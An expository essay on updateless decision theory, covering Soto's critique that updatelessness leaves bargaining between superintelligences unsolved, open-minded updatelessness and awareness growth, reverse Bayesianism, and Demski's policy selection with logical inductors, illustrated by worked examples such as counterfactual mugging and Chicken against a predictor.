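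Even if an agent cares only about its own world, its beliefs can have the same effect. It might think that a powerful predictor in the puppy world simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies according to what happens there. This situation has the same structure as counterfactual mugging.

Demski replied to cousin_it that the argument would survive even if these hypotheses were nonsense, because broad priors contain a lot of nonsense that is hard to remove without learning. Demski thought the argument would be weaker if the hypotheses always made sense, because someone who believed they did could regard the puppies and rainbows as an ordinary counterfactual mugging and accept UDT's answer. *Geometric UDT* argues that giving all such hypotheses a probability of zero doesn't solve the problem, because human values may really be like this.

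A commenter on *Geometric UDT* accepted UDT's answer, arguing that if neither set of values depends on which world is real, the system has no reason to find out which one is, and should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this would be correct if even odds on puppies and rainbows were the best representation of what people want. But if the odds represent uncertainty about people's true values, and those values favor puppies, a universe full of rainbows is a catastrophe that the system could have avoided.

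The disagreement is about whether to maximize expected value by our explicit estimates or to seek some guarantee by our true values, whatever they are. Demski favours a guarantee, and proposes to obtain one by having the hypotheses bargain so that expected value under each is at least as high as an updateful system would give. But the guarantee lowers expected value under the prior. Compared with always making rainbows, following the evidence raises the outcome from 0 to 90 if people value puppies in both worlds, and lowers it from 200 to 100 if they value rainbows in both. An agent that trusts its even odds will therefore prefer always making rainbows, while one that wants to avoid the worst outcome under either set of values will follow the evidence.

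## The claim that updatelessness leaves most problems unsolved

Soto published *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* on 8 February 2024 in response to people who sometimes set aside problems about how superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) would treat one another, on the grounds that such systems would "just be Updateless". They said this most often about conflict among several powerful systems and about *acausal trade*, in which agents that cannot communicate or affect each other cooperate by working out what the other would do. They hoped that updateless agents would keep any bargain they would have wanted to strike beforehand, and so would trade well and avoid ruinous fights.

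Soto doubted that anyone has a satisfactory way to implement updatelessness. Soto also doubted that superintelligences would adopt it automatically, or that it would greatly improve their bargaining if they did. The post drew on Soto's research with Demski and on conversations with staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict involving advanced AI.

### What an agent loses by using a fact

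Soto's argument starts from a trade-off. An agent that lets its action depend on a fact gains the value of that information, because it can fit the action to the fact. But each version of the agent then acts only for the world in which it finds itself, so the agent loses whatever those versions could have gained by coordinating. Soto calls this benefit of coordination "strategicness".

The quiz about the trillionth digit of pi shows both benefits once we add a prize. Suppose the host pays $600 for correctly saying whether the digit is even or odd. Afterwards the predictor uses the same digit as a logical coin, on the usual terms. The agent starts out thinking even and odd are equally likely, and it has time to compute the digit before the quiz. If it ignores the digit in the quiz, it has to guess, but ignoring the digit when it meets the predictor leads it to pay when asked.

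| Where the agent uses the digit | Quiz | Predictor | Expected value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both | $600 | $0 | $600 |
| In neither | $300 | $450 | $750 |
| Only in the quiz | $600 | $450 | $1,050 |
| Only with the predictor | $300 | $0 | $300 |

An agent that had to treat the digit the same way on both occasions would do better to ignore it, unless the prize were above $900. But if the agent can treat the two occasions differently, it gets the full value of both.

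Two days later, Soto published *The lattice of partial updatelessness*, which describes the range of such choices. It matches each commitment to a set of facts that the agent resolves not to act on. The empty set gives a fully updateful agent, and the set of all facts gives a fully updateless one. Three facts allow eight commitments, and twenty allow more than a million. Many pairs of commitments can't be ranked. For example, an agent that ignores only one fact is neither more nor less updateless than an agent that ignores only a different one.

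### The regress

Soto argues that the agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because the same problem arises when it chooses among the facts. If the rule for choosing depends on what the facts are, the agent has already lost its coordination. If the rule doesn't depend on them, Soto says, the agent is being updateless and isn't using the information at all.

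The first half of this is right. If an agent already knows the digit is even when it considers whether to ignore that fact, it will refuse to pay, and the predictor will have foreseen this.

The second half goes too far. The agent can adopt the rule "use the digit in the quiz and ignore it with the predictor" without knowing the digit, and its answer in the quiz will still depend on the digit. The regress therefore shows that an agent has to choose its rule before it looks, but not that every such rule loses one of the two benefits. Soto accepted this in the reply to Yudkowsky.

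Most of the point had already been conceded in a footnote to the original post. If the agent could foresee every use of the digit, it could use the digit on those occasions and ignore it on all others. If it instead knew every occasion on which coordination would help, it could ignore the digit on those and use it on all others. So the agent needs only one complete list. Soto answered that we usually have neither, and may not even know which facts we could learn.

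The argument therefore rests on limited foresight, and the table illustrates what failures of foresight cost. An agent that uses the digit by default loses $450 in expectation if it fails to anticipate the predictor, while one that ignores the digit by default loses $300 if it fails to anticipate the quiz. Without a complete list, the agent has to choose its default by guessing which kind of unanticipated problem will cost it more.

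### Why a longer list doesn't settle it

Instead of writing a list, an agent could wait until a new situation came up and ask what its earlier self would have wanted, which is how Yudkowsky describes learning. This works if the earlier self had some view of situations like the new one. It is less clear what to do if the earlier self had never conceived of them. Soto compares this to a board game in which a player discovers that a planned move is against the rules. The plan no longer specifies a legal move, and any repair may involve some of the updating that the player had meant to avoid.

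Limited computation is another problem. Suppose an agent picks one of two actions before each of three observations, and each observation can take two values. It must plan for seven histories, counting the one in which it has seen nothing yet, so it has 2⁷ = 128 policies. With ten observations, there are 1,023 histories and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ policies. An agent couldn't compare that many one by one, so it would have to estimate which are good.

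Those estimates take thought, and the results of thinking are information too. Diffractor's *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* (2024) calls them *unplanned observations*, things an agent learns without having decided beforehand how it would react. If an agent has to think before it knows how its actions affect other situations, it can't leave every decision to its self from before it started thinking. It could try to plan its reactions to its own conclusions, but planning would take more thinking and produce more conclusions. Soto's regress is harder to escape here, because the agent needs the information to write the rule.

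The benefits of learning are also hard to foresee. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) note that the usual guarantees about the value of information assume an agent with fixed options and settled values. They extend the mathematics to agents that are unsure what they value, and prove that under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility. An agent may therefore underestimate what it would lose by committing now if it counts only better information about the world.

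### Attempts to have both

Soto reviewed several attempts to combine learning with coordination and concluded that none had succeeded. One was functional decision theory (FDT), a variant of UDT from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Soto objects that FDT doesn't address how to combine learning with coordination. It needs a prior about how one computation affects others, and it maximizes expected utility under that prior at a single moment. FDT has no rule for when the prior should change, so an FDT agent with a bad prior can commit too early in the game of Chicken, just as other agents can.

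Soto and Demski tried to build learning in from the start. They used *logical inductors*, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them with more computation. Soto presented the work in 2023 and wrote a rough report on it, which lists tiling among the properties a decision theory should have. By Soto's account, the framework made the trade-off look more fundamental and left the choice of which facts to update on as a free parameter. Soto was fairly sure that any agent that isn't completely updateless could sometimes gain from being able to bind itself, but thought complete updatelessness was a bad idea for other reasons.

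A commenter on Soto's post proposed a simple dividing line, under which an agent updates on the results of computations but not on observations of the world. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It still pays when the coin is physical but refuses when the coin is a digit of pi, a loss the commenter was willing to accept. Soto replied with the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that there is no sharp boundary between truths of logic and truths about the world. The commenter answered that a program's observations come in through a definite channel, so the boundary is clear enough for a machine. That seems right for the cases at hand. Soto also objected that rivals might not respect the same line, and might profit by committing before they had thought things through. Redrawing the line doesn't remove this worry, because it concerns what other agents will do.

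Soto also mentioned unpublished results by Diffractor suggesting that good updateless policies might not be too hard to compute. The results assumed that the world contains few facts that an agent would be worse off for learning. This is the same kind of assumption as the absence of traps in theories of learning, and it excludes many of the cases that worried Soto.

Seven weeks after Soto's post, *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) began a series on adapting UDT to agents with limited computing power. Diffractor planned ten parts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but in December 2025 the Alignment Forum listed only the first five. The fourth part, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, discusses when an agent should defer to its earlier self, a question that Soto's free parameter leaves open.

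Its starting point is the reasoning behind Good's theorem, which favours waiting as long as one condition holds for every action A:

expected utility of committing to A now ≤ expected value of its later estimate of A, if it waits.

Diffractor calls this the most dubious assumption in the argument. It fails if a rival can see commitments the agent makes today but isn't clever enough to predict what the agent will do tomorrow. Committing to A today then achieves something that doing A tomorrow would not. It also fails if the agent can foresee that its later estimates will be wrong.

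Diffractor then proposed using different beliefs for different effects of an action. For effects on its own future, an agent uses its current beliefs. For effects on worlds that might have been, it uses the beliefs of its most recent past self that didn't yet know which world was real. In counterfactual mugging, that is the self just before the coin lands, so the agent pays. That self's beliefs would reflect everything it had learned by then, including any evidence that the coin was biased. The agent can break these commitments if the stakes turn out to be far higher than the earlier self imagined. Diffractor admitted to still being somewhat confused about the principle behind the proposal, and had not managed to make the algorithm work with a logical inductor.

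The same post describes a way of updating that never conflicts with earlier plans. It comes from Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which agents plan for the worst case among a set of possible environments. After an observation, the agent also keeps track of how probable its present situation was and how much expected utility comes from the cases in which that situation never arises. In counterfactual mugging, the second quantity includes the reward after tails, so the agent pays. This method avoids planning for every history at the outset, but both quantities come from the agent's earlier beliefs, so mistakes in those beliefs still affect its decisions.

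### How unlikely Soto thinks success is

Soto's conclusion covers four claims about superintelligences:

- Most of them will converge on the same clearly specified level of updatelessness.
- That level will be high.
- They will all be able to reason from roughly the same position of ignorance, and so trade acausally with minds of every kind, including humans.
- When they deal with each other directly, they will easily reach outcomes that nobody could improve on without making somebody else worse off, and will avoid commitment races.

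Soto denied that this is very likely (above 80%, as the post defines it) and personally considered it unlikely (below 50%). It is unclear whether these figures apply to each claim or to all four together. If the claims were independent and each had a probability of 80%, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%, so someone could be confident of each and still agree with Soto about the set. In a later comment, Soto said one form of direct cooperation was perhaps among the likelier items on the list, which suggests that Soto judged the claims separately. The figures are Soto's personal estimates and don't come from a model.

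Soto's underlying argument is that we can't just assume a superintelligence will solve bargaining problems. Soto thinks the common expectation that it will solve whatever baffles us is a good rule for tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go. But beating a copy of yourself at Go doesn't get easier as you improve, and Soto puts bargaining in this category because smarter agents find better ways both to cooperate and to cheat. Soto acknowledges that the ability to cooperate could grow faster than the ability to cheat, but anyone who relies on that needs to argue for it.

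Soto also asked whether competition would favour updateless agents, and compared them to gamblers. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly at even odds on an event with a 60% chance. A gambler who maximizes expected wealth stakes everything each time. After ten rounds, such gamblers have on average 6.2 times their starting sum, but more than 99% of them are ruined. The *Kelly rule* instead maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth, which here means staking 20% of current wealth each round. A Kelly bettor who wins six rounds and loses four is 22% ahead, and never goes broke. Soto likened the first gambler to an agent that commits to being aggressive because it expects others to yield. Such an agent does extremely well in a few worlds and badly in the rest. An updateful agent can always avoid a crash by adapting to its rival, so it might last longer.

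The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two gamblers can have the same beliefs and differ only in what they maximize, and an updateless agent could adopt the Kelly rule as its policy. The example counts against staking everything on one estimate, which an updateless agent will do only if its prior and utility function favour it. Soto also granted that rivals may exploit updateful agents until those agents have lost most of their resources. The post leaves open which effect would be stronger, whether in the training of AI systems or in later conflicts between them.

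### Dai's seven puzzles

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), UDT's inventor, Wei Dai, was already no longer sure that the theory was even on the right track, and listed seven problems, most of them "wide open".

Only one of the seven problems directly concerns the conflict between commitment and learning. Commitment races can occur in the order in which agents think as well as the order in which they act, and Dai saw no clear way to make an agent updateless about logic. Two more problems are about values. People seem to care about themselves in particular, but UDT's utility function ranks whole worlds without identifying anyone in them as "me". UDT also treats disputes about how to reason from one's own existence as differences in preference, without explaining where those preferences should come from.

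Two other problems concern what UDT requires. It assumes that an agent can read its own source code and use it to work out which other agents will decide as it does, which humans can't do. It also needs an account of what would follow if a computation had a different output, and no agreed account exists.

The remaining two are about other agents. Dai says that game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents, and gives one case in which CDT agents do better. Many UDT agents and a few CDT agents are paired at random to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can tell which kind the other player is. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. If 90% of the players use UDT, the UDT agents do best to cooperate, because they then average 2.7 and would get only 1 if they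 all defected. The CDT agents defect and average 4.6.

A commenter thought this was no more troubling than the fact that cheating benefits you when everyone trusts you. Dai was concerned that it weakens the case for UDT. Before a counterfactual mugging, a CDT agent would choose to become an agent that pays, but in this population it would rather stay as it is, so we can't say that every agent would choose to become more like a UDT agent.

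Kosoy objected to the phrase "wide open", citing progress on infra-Bayesianism, and thought that UDT's basic intuition was largely right even though every existing formal version was wrong. Dai was not persuaded because he had often seen approaches that looked close to a solution run into new problems.

### Does "most" hold up?

UDT still solves most of the problems that first made it attractive. Dai later recalled that it had seemed to handle Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, cooperation with a psychological twin, and reasoning from one's own existence. Dai's own list puts the last of these in doubt. Soto's argument doesn't overturn UDT's solutions to the other three, as long as the agent's prior describes the problem correctly. There has also been progress on tiling. Early work studied agents that had to prove their actions acceptable, and it ran into Löb's theorem, which limits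 what a proof system can prove about its own reliability. Demski and colleagues avoid this obstacle by studying agents that rely on probabilities.

In all these successes, only one agent really has to choose, because the predictor follows a fixed rule and the twin decides as the agent does. Another commenter on Soto's post concluded that people want something from decision theory that is available only in such simple cases, since games with several players don't reduce to games with one. Soto largely agreed, and described the obstacle as a feature of game theory more than a defect in how people had specified UDT.

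"Most" is therefore fair as an answer to the motto, which was about conflict and trade among agents that are all trying to predict one another. But it has no support as a count of the problems in decision theory, since Soto never lists them, and several of Dai's puzzles have little to do with Soto's reason for doubt. Soto also didn't claim that the trade-off must be severe in practice. Agents that knew enough about how their real counterparts think might reduce it to almost nothing, though Soto was unsure about being that optimistic.

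## Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

An agent's earlier self may never have thought of the situation the agent is now in. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, July 2023) proposed a remedy for this problem seven months before Soto pointed it out. When the agent thinks of something new, it works out what prior it should have had if it had thought of this at the start, and it follows the policy that this prior recommends. Ordinary evidence still doesn't change its prior, although Demski later extended the idea to some kinds of learning. Macé, Clifton and Kollin wanted to keep AI systems from making catastrophic commitments, which a system might make if it rushed to bind itself before its rivals did.

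### Uncertainty and unawareness

Someone who is unaware of a possibility, unlike someone who is uncertain about it, has not thought of it and so cannot give it a probability. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine a person wondering what film a cinema will show. The person expects a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, which makes four possibilities. They might then realize that the film could be a drama, which adds two more, or that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow, which splits each of the four in two. Both changes are examples of *awareness growth*.

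Conditionalization can't produce either change. It only moves probability among the possibilities an agent already has, so someone who is certain that the film is a thriller or a comedy can never come to expect a drama by conditionalizing.

An agent can't easily avoid the problem by including every possibility in its prior from the start. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, illustrates this with a coin. A person who is certain that a coin is fair will still give even odds on the next toss after 100 heads in a row. The person could allow for coins with any fixed bias, but would then take a long run of alternating heads and tails as a sign that the coin is fair. Expanding the prior to cover one more pattern still leaves out others. Weinstein compares having to anticipate them all to having to choose a complete chess strategy before the first move.

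Even in theory, no prior can include every possible truth, as de Heide (2021) notes in *Bayesian learning*. An argument going back to Hilary Putnam shows why, at least for agents that compute. For any prior that a computer can calculate, we can build a sequence of coin tosses by always choosing the side that the prior rates as less likely to come next. A computer could generate this sequence, yet an agent with that prior never assigns more than 50% probability to the actual result of the next toss. The argument fails for the Solomonoff distribution only because no computer can calculate it.

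An agent can't plan its response to a particular new idea either. Pettigrew (2022) points out in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* that once we consider how we would respond to a new possibility, we are already aware of it. An agent can still be disposed to respond in a certain way, and this matters for updateless agents because a predictor can foresee such a disposition even when the agent can't.

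### Closed and open minds

Macé and colleagues call an agent *closed-mindedly updateless* if it ignores awareness growth and keeps to its current plan. Such an agent is dynamically consistent, but its plan may leave out something important. If the plan proves impossible, as in Soto's board game, the agent could follow the closest policy that is still possible, or be open-minded only in such cases.

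An *open-mindedly updateless* agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities. It asks what probabilities it should have given at the outset to all the possibilities it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that is best under the revised prior, among those that fit what it has already done.

The agent doesn't count its observations as evidence when it revises its prior. An observation may have given it the new idea, but the revised prior is supposed to be the one it should have had before observing anything. An agent that conditionalized would also update these probabilities on what it had seen, and would then lose the benefits of being updateless.

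### Alice and the crazy predictor

The main example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. To *dare* is to keep going. The predictor moves first, but it knows exactly how Alice would respond to either move and chooses whatever is best for itself. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. (If both swerve, she gets something between 0 and −1.)

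At first, Alice thinks only of this *normal* type of predictor. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, it will dare and she will get −1. If her policy is to dare whatever happens, it will swerve and she will get 0. She therefore decides always to dare.

Then the predictor dares. Alice had assigned this probability zero, so she can't conditionalize on it, since that would mean dividing by zero. The surprise makes her think of a *crazy* type of predictor, which dares regardless of her policy. Macé and colleagues assume that she thinks of this explanation, although she might also have wondered whether her senses had deceived her. The crazy type could still be rational. In a more realistic negotiation, it might have committed to a principle of fairness that Alice had never considered.

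Let p be the probability that Alice thinks she should have given to the crazy type at the outset. Her two policies then compare as follows:

| Alice's policy | Against the normal type | Against the crazy type | Expected value under the revised prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is better when p is above 1/10. If Alice had no reason to favour either type and gave each a probability of 1/2, always daring would be worth −5, so she would swerve. A closed-minded Alice would ignore the new idea and dare again, and they would crash if the predictor was crazy.

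The example also shows that an open-minded agent has little in common with an updateful one. An updateful Alice would swerve whatever p was, because the predictor has already dared and crashing is worse than giving way. But if p is 1/20, always daring is worth −0.5, and an open-minded Alice keeps to that policy. She can work out that the predictor must be crazy, since a normal one would have swerved after foreseeing that she would dare. She dares knowing that she will crash, for the same reason that an updateless agent hands over $100 after seeing heads.

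### How a rival can exploit an open mind

Suppose p is above 1/10 and Alice is in fact facing a normal predictor. It foresees that if it dares, Alice will think of the crazy type, revise her prior and swerve, so it dares. Alice gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* in this sense if two conditions can hold together. Some type of adversary does best by making the agent aware of something, and the policy that the agent then considers best does worse against that type than its earlier policy would have done. They define two kinds of open-minded agent, which respond to this danger differently:

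- The *ex-ante optimal* version always follows the best available policy under its revised prior.
- The *unexploitable* version does the same unless this would make it exploitable. In that case, it keeps to a policy that it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

No agent can always be both optimal and unexploitable. Once the predictor has dared, Alice can only dare or swerve. If p is above 1/10, swerving is the better policy under her revised prior, but it lets a normal predictor exploit her, which daring would prevent. The same conflict arises whenever an adversary can introduce an idea that makes a change of policy worthwhile overall but harmful in the worlds where that adversary is present.

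The three researchers prefer the optimal version because it can do better on average. Compared with always daring, swerving leaves Alice 9 better off against a crazy predictor and 1 worse off against a normal one. Her expected gain is 9p − (1 − p), or 10p − 1. If p is 1/2, she gains 4 on average by being exploitable. The unexploitable version gives up this gain because it is based only on what happens against the exploiter.

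A commenter asked why this was any less objectionable than ordinary exploitation, in which someone threatens you because they have learned that you give in to threats. A coauthor replied that an Alice who had known about both types from the start, and given them the same probabilities, would also have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of her then too. The coauthor thought that awareness growth gives rivals an incentive to tell an agent only about things it would have wanted to know from the start.

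This reply works if p depends only on what Alice should have believed before the game. If she gives a high prior probability to any strange type of rival that somebody shows her, her rivals can invent types to exploit her. A normal predictor gains nothing by daring if p is 1/20, but it wins every time if p is 1/2. So how easy it is to exploit an open-minded Alice depends on how she sets the probability of a new hypothesis.

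### What probability should a new hypothesis have?

The most discussed rule for this is *reverse Bayesianism*, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, it should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. In symbols, if A and B are incompatible possibilities that the agent already had in mind, P is its old probability function and P⁺ its new one, then

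P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

For example, someone who thought a film was twice as likely to be German as French should still think so after realizing that it might be a drama.

This rule doesn't settle what Alice should do, because it doesn't fully determine the new probabilities, as Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*. Suppose Alice had thought that normal predictors were either cautious or bold, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. After she thinks of the crazy type, she could give the cautious, bold and crazy types 62%, 31% and 7%, or 40%, 20% and 40%. Both keep the old two-to-one ratio of cautious to bold, but she dares under the first and swerves under the second. In the original example, she had only one type in mind, so there was no ratio to keep.

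The rule can also require the wrong ratios. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who sees their partner entering their best friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late. The person concludes that the two are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Someone else then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party. This new possibility makes the affair less likely relative to friendship, and it seems rational to change the ratio. Steele and Stefánsson argue that new hypotheses often change the relative likelihood of old ones in this way, so there is no general way to separate the beliefs that a new idea affects from those it doesn't.

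Mahtani (2020) argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no formal restriction will save the rule. She compares two cases. In the first, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with the landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and give a probability of 1/2 to its being Bob and 1/2 to its being the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the second, you are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe it has a lion on its tails side. You give heads and the lion a probability of 1/2 each. Then you learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on that side instead.

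| | Flat | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Landlord 1/2; Bob, the only tenant, 1/2 | Heads 1/2; lion, the only tails design, 1/2 |
| New possibility | Another tenant | Stonehenge on the tails side |
| Ratio that should stay the same | Landlord to Bob | Heads to tails |
| Ratio that should change | Landlord to tenants in general | Heads to lion |

If we applied the rule to every pair in either case, the new possibility would get probability zero. "Tenant" and "Bob" had equal probabilities before, so they would need equal probabilities afterwards, which would leave nothing for anyone else. We could drop some of the pairs, but the two cases need different pairs even though they have the same structure and the same numbers. So no rule that considers only structure and numbers can be right about both.

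Mahtani's explanation is that people already have attitudes towards things they haven't consciously considered. Someone who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished to find another tenant, while a first-time guest would hardly be surprised. If this is right, Alice could set p partly by asking how much a crazy predictor would have astonished her. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, thinks reverse Bayesianism may have been applied to the wrong task. Roussos separates changes in which possibilities an agent recognizes from the later step of giving them probabilities, and argues that we need a theory of those changes before we can state any rule for assigning the probabilities.

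Macé and colleagues cite these objections and don't rely on reverse Bayesianism. Their proposal needs a method for setting priors, which they expect to come from elsewhere. They mention one possibility, that Alice might consider how evolution would have shaped her rivals and how often it would have produced one willing to crash.

### Going back to the start

An agent can set its probabilities again from the beginning instead of adjusting the old ones. Philosophers use the term *ur-priors* for the beliefs an agent has, or should have, before it acquires any evidence. Chris Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* had already suggested that an agent should estimate its initial beliefs and carry out its part of the plan with the highest expected utility under them. The proposal doesn't discuss awareness growth, but it comes close to open-minded updatelessness if we take an ur-prior to be what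 the agent should have believed had it been more aware. The ur-prior then changes as the agent thinks of new possibilities, and the best plan may change too.

Pettigrew reaches a similar starting point without being updateless. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics and divide your probability equally among liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that there are two quite different kinds of liberal. You might decide that you would have given each of the four positions 1/4 if you had known about them all, and so raise the total for liberals from 1/3 to 1/2. Pettigrew thinks your old probabilities lose their authority when you realize this, and that you may then set new ur-priors and conditionalize them on all your evidence. Your beliefs about unrelated matters, such as how many white rhinos are left, can stay the same.

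An open-minded updateless agent forms the new ur-prior but does not conditionalize it. Alice would use the ur-prior itself to choose her policy, while an agent that followed Pettigrew would first update on the predictor having dared, and would then swerve whatever the value of p.

In the example of Jan, Alice's best policy can also depend on how she divides up the possibilities. If she gives equal probabilities to the crazy type and nine kinds of normal predictor, p is 1/10 and her two policies are equally good. With a tenth kind of normal predictor, p falls to 1/11 and she should always dare. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains our responses to awareness growth much less than it constrains our responses to evidence. This is a difficulty for open-minded updatelessness, because there may be no single prior that an agent "should have had".

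### What it costs to replace a model

A standard argument for conditionalizing is that anyone who revises their beliefs in another way can fall victim to a *Dutch book*. This is a set of bets that each look acceptable when someone offers them but together guarantee a loss. Weinstein shows that this cost is small for an agent that rarely departs from conditionalization. Suppose the agent conditionalizes unless its observations cast serious doubt on its whole model of the world, in which case it adopts a new one. Let α be the probability, under its initial beliefs, that it will ever replace its model, and let M be the most it can lose in total on bets it makes after doing so. Then

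guaranteed loss ≤ α × M.

If the agent thinks there is a 5% chance it will ever change models and limits its later losses to $100, nobody can guarantee themselves more than $5 at its expense.

The proof uses the agent's initial beliefs to calculate the expected value of every bet. Bets the agent accepts before any change of model have an expected value of at least zero. Bets it accepts afterwards can lose at most M in total, and only in worlds where it changes models, so their expected value is at least −αM. A loss that happens in every world can't be greater than the expected loss, so a guaranteed loss can be at most αM. The agent has to keep α low over its whole life, because an agent that changed models after every unlikely event would probably change them often.

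This supports the general idea that an agent can reconsider its model without becoming badly inconsistent. But it doesn't protect Alice, because Weinstein's agent gives some probability to everything it might observe, while Alice gave none to the event that made her revise her prior. The theorem also assumes that the agent's observations don't depend on how it would react to them, but a normal predictor dares because Alice would react by swerving.

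### Would a catch-all be enough?

A commenter on the proposal thought Alice didn't need to revise her prior. She could admit from the start that her model was imperfect, give some probability to "something I haven't thought of", and choose the best policy as usual. Philosophers call such a hypothesis a *catch-all*. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make good sense of one, since it would have to grasp a complete set of possibilities to know what was left over. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) defends catch-alls and argues that becoming aware of something means learning to make finer distinctions among possibilities the prior already covered.

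One of the people who made the proposal agreed that Alice should have a catch-all and that it might keep her from making some bad commitments. But having a catch-all doesn't settle what she should do when a specific hypothesis comes to mind. Suppose she reserves 20% for unknown types of predictor and guesses that always daring would cost her 3 on average against them. Always daring is then worth −0.6. If swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1 against every type, she commits to daring. Later she thinks of the crazy type and assigns it 15 of those 20 percentage points. Always daring is now worth at most −1.5, and she again has to choose between her original estimate and the revised one.

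A catch-all could limit exploitation if every new hypothesis had to draw its probability from the catch-all. If Alice reserved only 8%, she could never give the crazy type more than 8%, so no rival could make her swerve by giving her new ideas. De Heide discusses such a rule in connection with *open-minded Bayesianism*, the theory of statistical learning that open-minded updatelessness is named after. The limit would help Alice only if 8% was about right, because if crazy predictors were common, she would crash into them just as a closed-minded agent would.

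### Can an agent reconstruct its prior?

Another commenter, who had written an early account of commitment races, found the reconstructed prior "fishy". To reconstruct it, an agent has to set aside everything it has observed but keep everything it has worked out by reasoning. The commenter doubted, as Soto did, that an agent can separate the two so cleanly. Reasoning also takes time and can lead to new commitments.

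Suppose an agent first hears of the trillionth digit of pi when a predictor shows it a proof that the digit is even and asks for $100. To be open-minded, the agent must decide what probability it should have given to "even" before it saw the proof. One half seems reasonable here, but there is no accepted method for choosing such priors for mathematical claims in general. One of the authors granted this, but replied that every decision theory that uses priors over mathematical facts has this problem. That is fair, but those theories include most versions of UDT, so the problem remains just as serious.

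Evidence can also affect a reconstructed prior without the agent noticing. De Heide found that agents who follow the existing versions of open-minded Bayesianism may fail to converge on the truth even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis to them. People can keep proposing new hypotheses that fit the past data too closely, and each can take probability away from the true one. De Heide's solution is to give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting old data. Similarly, Alice thought of the crazy type because it explained what she had just seen, but she has to set p as if she hadn't seen it.

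Soto holds that open-mindedness does not remove the trade-off between learning and coordination. For example, Alice's readiness to swerve leaves her 9 better off against a crazy predictor but 1 worse off against a normal one. An open-minded agent also has to decide whether each change of mind counts as awareness growth, which may alter its policy, or as evidence, which may not. When the predictor dares, Alice gets a new idea and evidence for it at the same time. Her advantage over a closed-minded agent is that she can weigh the two types of predictor against each other.

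### When an open-minded agent would close its mind

An agent that is open-minded now may not stay that way. Macé and colleagues think it would want to make itself closed-minded only if at least one of three conditions held:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent expects that staying open-minded might give it beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse.
- Others treat closed-minded agents differently. For example, a fixed policy may be easier to simulate, and so may work better as a commitment.

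The last condition is likely to hold in games like Chicken. If Alice has thought only of normal predictors, she may still suspect that a rival could talk her out of always daring. She would then see a reason to close her mind and no reason to keep it open, because the crashes she would risk involve a type of predictor she hasn't thought of yet.

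## Letting early beliefs choose the policy while they improve

An open-minded agent revises its prior when it thinks of something new, but it still doesn't update that prior on ordinary evidence. Demski has proposed several compromises that go further. In most of them, the agent has two sets of beliefs. It uses an older, less informed set to choose its policy, and the policy responds to information from the newest set. Both sets improve over time, but the older one always lags.

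### Choosing a policy after a short computation

Demski described an early version in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), which is about facts an agent learns by calculating. The agent uses a logical inductor, which works like a market where simulated traders bet on mathematical statements. The price of a statement serves as its probability. Prices become more accurate as the market runs, because traders profit from any mistakes they can find.

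Suppose the agent can run its inductor for n steps before it has to act. It could run all n steps and then take the action with the highest expected utility, but that would make it updateful. Policy selection works differently:

1. The agent runs the inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n.
2. It uses the prices at that point to choose a policy, which is a program that takes later prices as its input and returns an action.
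3. It runs the inductor for the full n steps, gives the new prices to the policy, and does what the policy returns.

One available policy is to take whatever action the later prices favour. In ordinary problems this policy is best, so the agent still benefits from the longer computation.

The agent must also explore by occasionally choosing a policy more or less at random. An agent offered $5 or $10 might start out believing that taking the $10 would cost it money. Without exploration, it would never take the $10 and never find out that it was wrong.

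In a version of counterfactual mugging that uses a distant digit of pi, the predictor asks for $100 if the digit is even. Working out the digit takes 5,000 steps, and the agent chooses its policy after 1,000. At that point it assigns even and odd a probability of about one half each, so a policy of paying has an expected value of about $450. The agent later learns that the digit is even and still pays, because it chose that policy. If it had chosen its policy after 10,000 steps, it would have known the digit was even and refused.

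### A predictor slower than the agent

Policy selection also handles a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. As before, one box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. But this predictor has much less computing time than the agent, so the agent can work out what the predictor has done.

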